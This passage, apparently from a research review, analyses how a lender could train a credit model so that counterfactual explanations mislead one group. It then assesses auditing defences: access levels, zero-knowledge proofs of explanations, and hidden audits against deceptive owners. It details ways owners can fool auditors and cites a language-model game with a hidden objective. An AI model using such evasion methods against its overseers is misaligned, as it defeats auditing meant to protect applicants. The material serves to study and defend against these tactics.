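An auditor could also check whether the same small shift helps both groups equally. This would identify a model with pockets only for men, provided the auditor tried a shift close enough to δ. It would miss a model whose pockets are open to everyone, even if the owner used them only for men. The auditor would also need a benchmark, because ordinary networks may respond somewhat differently for different groups.

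Of the candidate remedies, only disclosing the training objective bears directly on intent. An owner could hardly publish a term that makes recourse easy for men after a secret shift to their inputs. But some misleading objectives look respectable, such as one that declares only a penalty on the difference between the groups' search distances. That looks like a fairness measure, but training can also reduce the penalty by changing where searches get stuck, even if nobody intended that.

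Gupta and Nokhiz considered leaving the decision boundary unchanged and choosing counterfactuals of equal cost for both groups, but rejected the idea because people could still act on any lower-cost one. They concluded that the minimum costs have to be equal. A reader of a disclosed objective should therefore check whether it refers to the nearest counterfactual or only to the one a particular search returns.

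The effects of a training objective depend on its settings as well as its formula. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a model's owner could use their method to steer explanations towards features that are harder for some groups to change, such as education. Ross and colleagues let Δ, the set of allowed changes, differ between individuals, which could help people with fewer options or give one group easier changes to make.

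Exact comparison of the groups is the strongest of these tests because it depends on the finished model, not on the owner's account of the training. Disclosing the training objective helps explain a difference once someone has found it, but an owner can publish one objective and train with another.

### Defences that the owner has to choose

No published test has tried any of the three methods against a dishonest owner. Gupta and Nokhiz, Ross and colleagues, and Altmeyer and colleagues all assume that whoever trains the model wants the stated result. The attacks in the 2026 experiments altered the inputs to honestly trained networks, whereas manipulation through the training objective alters the network itself. Only the test of model size included an owner trying to manipulate explanations.

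These objectives can therefore protect an honest lender's customers from accidental failures, such as approvals in regions without real cases, but they don't stop a lender who prefers the manipulative objective. Requiring Counterfactual Training at some point in the process wouldn't be enough either, because a dishonest lender could begin with it and switch to the manipulative objective afterwards. Altmeyer and colleagues found in early tests that Counterfactual Training still works when it begins halfway through training, but nobody seems to have tested how much of the robustness would remain after a switch to the manipulative objective.

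A rule requiring a linear model is easier to enforce because an auditor with the model's parameters can confirm that the model is linear without knowing how the owner trained it.

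## What can an auditor establish, and with what access?

Whether an auditor can detect an altered training objective depends largely on what the model's owner must disclose. With the model's parameters, she can run tests that are impossible with explanation letters alone, but companies resist sharing parameters because they regard them as trade secrets.

### Explanations only

Suppose a regulator has only copies of the letters that refused applicants received. Hinns and colleagues found that with so little access, cherry-picked explanations are very hard to tell from others. The altered objective may be easier to notice, even without access to the model. Favoured applicants get letters from searches that start with δ added, so for the Wachter search on Communities and Crime, the changes described in the letters would have an average cost of 1.76 for the non-protected group and 35.68 for the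 protected group.

The auditor would have to collect the letters from the applicants, though. If she asked the bank for them, it could rerun the search without δ and hand over those results. An owner who favoured only a few people would also be harder to detect. If a tenth of the non-protected group got the easier route, the group's average would be about 32 and the gap would be 3.7, almost the same as the 3.59 on the unmodified model.

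With the Wachter search, many favoured communities may also get nearly the same advice, spread over as many as 99 tiny changes, because δ is the same for all of them and a search that starts at an approved point hardly moves. Ordinary advice varies with how far each case is from approval. If the letters list every change without much rounding, the auditor could average the changes to estimate δ. This wouldn't work for the sparse variant, whose searches went far beyond x + δ, and nobody seems to have tried averaging on any of the models.

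### Queries to the model

An auditor with query access can check whether each counterfactual is valid, but this check can't detect the manipulation, because a manipulated model's counterfactuals are all valid. Submitting each applicant's data twice, once as a man and once as a woman, does not reveal a small region of approved inputs nearby, because both versions are outside it.

If the auditor has estimated δ from the letters, she can add it to each refused woman's data and check whether the model approves the changed application. This takes one query per woman and would be strong evidence of whether women can use the short route to approval at all.

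Without an estimate of δ, the auditor has to guess its direction. Suppose a shift is useful if it points within 60 degrees of δ, so that at least half its length lies along δ. With the 7 searchable features of German Credit, about one random shift in 10 would be useful. With the 99 features of Communities and Crime, about one in 17 million would be, because each additional feature adds another direction in which the shift can deviate from δ.

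The true odds may be better, since the model may approve a wide region around x + δ, and other shifts may lead to other approved regions. Slack and colleagues didn't measure the size of these regions. Still, finding nothing with a few thousand random shifts on a model with 99 features is hardly evidence in the owner's favour.

If the model returns scores, the auditor can change one feature at a time and see which changes raise the score. This takes 100 queries for one person, including one for the unchanged data. To find a single shift that works for many people, she has to improve it in small steps and repeat these queries for each person at every step. With 100 refused people and 1,000 steps, that makes 10 million queries, which a bank would notice and could refuse. If the model returns only approvals and refusals, this method barely works, because most tiny changes don't alter the decision.

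### The model's parameters

With the parameters, the auditor can calculate the slope in all 99 features at once on her own computer, and the owner can't see what she tries. She can then repeat the first stage of the manipulation with the model frozen:

min_s E_np[(f(x + s) − 1)²] + E_np[d(x, x + s)]

The auditor searches for one shift in the inputs that gets refused men approved and another that gets refused women approved. She then compares how many people each shift gets approved and how large it has to be. This search also uses hill climbing, so it can get stuck before finding the best shift. She should therefore start it from several places, and a failed search doesn't rule out manipulation by the owner. If the network is small enough, she can avoid this problem with an exact search.

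A successful shift does not by itself show that the model was manipulated, because ordinary networks may have such shifts too. The auditor would have to train several ordinary networks on the bank's data and compare her result with theirs, so she also needs access to the training data.

The auditor also has to confirm that she has the right parameters. The simplest check is to run the model on the files of past applicants and compare its decisions with the ones they received. A match on a few hundred files makes it unlikely that she has a completely different model, but two similar models could agree on all of them.

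### Training code and records

The second stage of the altered objective is easy to spot in the code. It runs a counterfactual search inside the training loop, averages the results by group, and adds a fixed vector to the men's data only. The first two features alone aren't grounds for objection, because methods intended to help applicants also have them, but an auditor would find it much harder to think of an honest reason for the third.

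The owner might show the auditor code other than the code that trained the model. The auditor can check by rerunning the training with the same data and random seeds and seeing whether it produces the same model, which is practical for networks like those of 2021. A mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty, however, since even the two descriptions that Slack and colleagues published of their own training disagree with each other.

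The explanation service's records may be more useful to an auditor than the training code. The owner has to add the perturbation δ to a favoured applicant's data each time that applicant gets an explanation, so a log of the search's inputs would contain data that don't match the applicant's file. The auditor can compare the two without knowing anything about neural networks. She would find nothing if the owner told the applicant about the easier counterfactual outside the official system, for example by phone.

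Some experimental evidence suggests that this level of access helps. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only query it. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective. The game used a language model, and nobody seems to have run a similar game with manipulated counterfactuals.

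### Should the auditor keep her search secret?

An auditor could protect herself by not announcing which counterfactual search she will use, but Slack and colleagues expected that fairness audits might well be public, like the US Environmental Protection Agency's emissions tests.

The EPA had been combining published tests with undisclosed ones for years by the time Slack and colleagues used it as an example of published testing. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software switched the emissions controls on during the published test and off on the road. Researchers connected with West Virginia University exposed this by road-testing the cars (Associated Press, 2015). In a letter of 25 September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers to expect additional tests under any conditions that normal driving might involve (EPA, 2015). Christopher Grundler, who ran the agency's vehicle programme, refused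 to describe the new tests, saying, "They don't need to know" (Good Morning America).

Manipulating counterfactual explanations resembles Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, because both depend on knowing the test procedure in advance. An auditor who used an unannounced search method would probably weaken the manipulation, as an unannounced road test would have in Volkswagen's case, but how much is unknown. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which had to recognise a test, a manipulated model processes an auditor's query like any other.

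Keeping the regulator's choice of search secret causes problems for honest lenders. On the unmodified Communities and Crime network, the disparity was 3.59 with the Wachter search and 24.41 with DiCE. The two searches measure distance slightly differently, but a lender could easily pass with one and fail with the other. A lender that doesn't know which search the regulator will run can't check its own model beforehand, and could reasonably complain about failing.

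A regulator could avoid much of this conflict by publishing the standard and keeping only the search secret. The standard would specify the distance measure, the features that may change, and how much farther away a letter's counterfactual may be than the nearest one. The auditor could then use whatever searches and starting points she liked. If she found an approved point much closer than the one in a letter, the bank could confirm it with one query, however she had found it. This works for individual letters, but a comparison of group averages is harder to defend unless she can prove that her search found the nearest points, because the result otherwise depends on how well the search did for each group.

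The auditor's search method may also leak during the audit. If she runs the search through the bank's own interface, the bank sees every point she tries, can work out the method, and could prepare the next version of the model for it. An auditor with the model's parameters doesn't have this problem.

### Proving that an explanation is genuine

Cryptography offers a way to check explanations without seeing the model's parameters. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for cases where a bank keeps its model confidential and has reasons to mislead applicants. In particular, the system guards against the bank using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or choosing the explanation method's settings to suit the case.

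The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find different weights that produce it. The number and size of the layers are public. The bank also publishes the settings of the explanation method or commits to them in the same way.

When an applicant submits her data, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank calculated the explanation correctly from the committed weights, but reveals nothing else about the weights. Her computer checks the proof without help from the bank.

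*ExpProof* works with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the bank model's outputs at random points around the applicant and reports the linear model's largest weights. A bank that chose the random points itself could keep drawing until it liked the result, so the bank and the applicant each supply a random number, and the sum determines the points. The bank then only has to prove that its fit is within a small margin of the best possible one, which is quicker than repeating the whole fitting process inside the proof.

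With 300 random points, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof on a server with 64 processors. The proof was 13 kilobytes, and the applicant needed 0.12 seconds to check it. That would be practical for loan decisions, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units. The German Credit version, with 20 inputs, had about 600 parameters, while the largest manipulated networks in the main experiments of 2021 had about 141,000. Rounding the weights for the cryptographic software reduced accuracy by about 1%.

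Yadav and colleagues didn't build a version for counterfactual searches. Their closest method is BorderLIME, which searches outward from the applicant in a few random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the closest point where that happens, which is a crude counterfactual. Proving a BorderLIME explanation took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the same variant of ordinary LIME. The Wachter search takes thousands of steps, so proving a full run would probably take much longer. Proving that a counterfactual is valid would take far less computation, since it needs only one evaluation of the model.

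A proof of the full search, including its starting point, would partly prevent the manipulation. The bank couldn't secretly add δ to a man's data and present the result as the output of the declared search, so men and women would both get letters from unshifted searches. But the altered objective steers those searches to distant counterfactuals. Everyone's letter would come with a valid proof, yet the letters sent to people with a pocket of approval nearby would still describe needlessly large changes.

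The proof shows that the bank ran the declared search on the declared model, but it doesn't rule out that the bank trained the model to manipulate that search's results. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system for LIME. An owner could still train a model to give innocuous explanations, usually by adding a term to the training loss. They write that preventing this would take a zero-knowledge proof of training, which other researchers have developed.

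Even a proof of training can establish only that the bank obtained its weights by following a certain procedure on certain data. The proof is just as valid if that procedure includes the altered objective, so someone still has to read the objective and decide whether it is acceptable.

A proof about the finished model would avoid that judgement. BorderLIME uses the stability radius, the largest distance around an input within which the decision never changes. For a refused applicant, this is the distance to her nearest counterfactual, if every feature may change. Yadav and colleagues point out that a developer can prove a radius for a neural network in advance without revealing the weights. They need only one radius that holds for all inputs, which would be close to zero if some applicants are near the boundary. But if the bank proved an individual radius of 1.8 for the applicant with the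 £45,000 letter, using the same distance measure as the letter, her counterfactual at 1.875 would be at most about 4% further away than the nearest one, however the bank had trained the model. It is an open question how much computation such proofs would take for every letter and a larger network.

### Audits of decisions

Most recent research on dishonest owners concerns decisions rather than explanations. The auditor submits a list of cases and compares approval rates across groups, and the owner changes some answers to make the rates look similar. Real applicants still get the unaltered decisions.

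Very few changes may be enough. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) prove that the owner has to alter at least

m ≥ (|d_true| − ε) · n_min

answers, where d_true is the real difference in approval rates, ε is the difference the auditor tolerates, and n_min is the number of cases from the smaller group. In an audit of 400 cases with 200 from each group, one altered answer changes a group's approval rate by 0.005. To hide a disparity of 0.01, the owner has to alter two.

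The auditor can include queries for which she already knows the model's true answer, perhaps because she submitted them earlier through the public service. Suppose she has k of these, and the owner fails to recognise each one with probability q. If the owner alters m of n answers, she catches the owner with probability 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. With two altered answers out of 400 and a q of 0.8, her chance of catching the owner is only 2% with 5 known answers and 18% with 50.

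Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding from the owner which cases the auditor checks. The owner must first label a much larger set of cases and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers she wants by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which entries she reads. Each query takes about a millisecond on a small database and under four seconds on an 8-gigabyte one. The table shows their estimates for an owner who wants to hide half the disparity from an auditor with 50 known answers. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and HateDay contains social media posts.

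| Data and groups | Altered answers, open audit | Altered answers, hidden audit | Caught, open audit | Caught, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

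The improvement depends on how cautious the owner is. The owner doesn't know which cases the auditor will read, so it has to keep the disparity below the tolerated level by a safety margin. In all seven settings that Godinot and colleagues tested, the margin in their theorem is larger than the tolerance, and the figures are for an owner who removes the entire disparity. An owner who removed only half would alter the same share of answers as in an open audit, and the known answers would expose it just as often. It would also fail the audit about half the time, because the auditor's sample could easily show a slightly larger disparity than the full set. Hiding the audit is still useful, but the 90% figure doesn't apply to every dishonest owner.

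An auditor can also use what she knows about the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who has collected her own cases with correct labels and becomes suspicious if the owner's answers disagree with those labels more often than a good model's would. They prove that this gives no protection if the owner knows what she considers plausible, because the owner can then pick answers that look both fair and plausible. Keeping the data set private helps, but only partly. In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, owners could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the number of queries grew from 100 to 5,000, the amount they could hide fell to zero for one easy task, recognising whether someone is smiling, but not in the other cases shown.

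Even from an honest audit, an auditor may learn little about the model the owner uses afterwards. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) assume that the owner can replace the audited model with any other that gives the same answers on the audited cases. They show that the disparity can then grow by at least (N − B)/s_max, where B is the number of audited cases, s_max is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the disparity if the owner reversed them.

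Suppose a bank has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves 300 of the men and 250 of the women, a disparity of 0.1. Reversing any of the decisions for the 200 refused men and the 250 approved women would widen the gap, so N is 450. After an audit of 100 cases, the bank can still add at least 0.7 to the disparity. The auditor would have to check 450 well-chosen cases out of 1,000 to rule out any increase. This is a worst case, because a real bank also wants a model that predicts well. In the experiments, the manipulation achieved with logistic regressions and neural networks stayed below the theoretical figure. Larger audits reduced it but did not eliminate it.

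Goyal and colleagues measured how much access, data and computing power contribute to an audit. They trained detectors on more than a thousand small classifiers for each of two tasks. In the first task, estimating the difference in approval rates, more queries and a larger detector helped most, and access to the model's internals hardly mattered. In the second, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different case. A detector given only approvals and refusals did no better than chance, with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random manipulated answer above a random honest one) of about 0.50. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. The order of these gains is more informative than their size because the classifiers had only five inputs and the cases were artificial.

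### Which of these results apply to explanations?

Known answers don't help an auditor detect the altered objective. The manipulated model returns the same answers to the auditor as to everyone else, so m in the formula above is zero, and so is the chance of catching the owner. Checking answers against private labels fails too, because most of the manipulated models are about as accurate as the unmodified one. A bank could approve men and women at the same rate and still offer them very different recourse.

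The owner may search from x + δ and present the result as the explanation for a man whose real data is x. An auditor who knows the declared search and can query the model can detect this by rerunning the search from x and comparing the results. This catches the use of δ in official letters. It can't detect the manipulation of the training objective, because the rerun search ends at the distant counterfactual, as the owner intended.

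The approach of Goyal and colleagues also suggests a test that nobody seems to have tried. A researcher could train several hundred ordinary and several hundred manipulated networks, then train a detector to tell them apart by their parameters. In Goyal and colleagues' results on language models, detectors of false statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from, but only 0.67 on other kinds. A detector trained on networks manipulated with the 2021 objective might therefore miss those manipulated with a modified version of it.

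Hidden queries could stop the owner from learning which search the auditor uses, although a set of cases fixed in advance doesn't suit a search in which each query depends on earlier answers. They could also stop the owner from favouring anyone. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets an applicant retrieve the closest accepted case from a bank's database without revealing her own data. The aim is to protect her privacy, but a bank that can't see who is asking also can't add δ for men only. The method finds only cases in the database, so it would miss a pocket that contains none, and the bank decides which cases to include.

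The principle behind the bound of Verma and colleagues applies even more strongly to explanations. Their auditor can in theory check everyone, because the population is finite. Counterfactuals can fall anywhere between the recorded cases, so any finite set of refused queries could miss a region where the model approves. An auditor limited to queries can therefore prove that a closer counterfactual exists by finding one, but she can't prove that none exists without a guarantee about how fast the score can change. With that guarantee, each refusal would rule out approval in a region around it, but the number of regions needed to cover the space grows rapidly as features are added.

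A bank could still pass an exact search with an unmanipulated model and introduce a manipulated one the following month. The commitment from *ExpProof* would help, because each later explanation would need a proof that matches the audited weights. When the bank retrains its model, it needs a new commitment, and the auditor has to repeat the audit.
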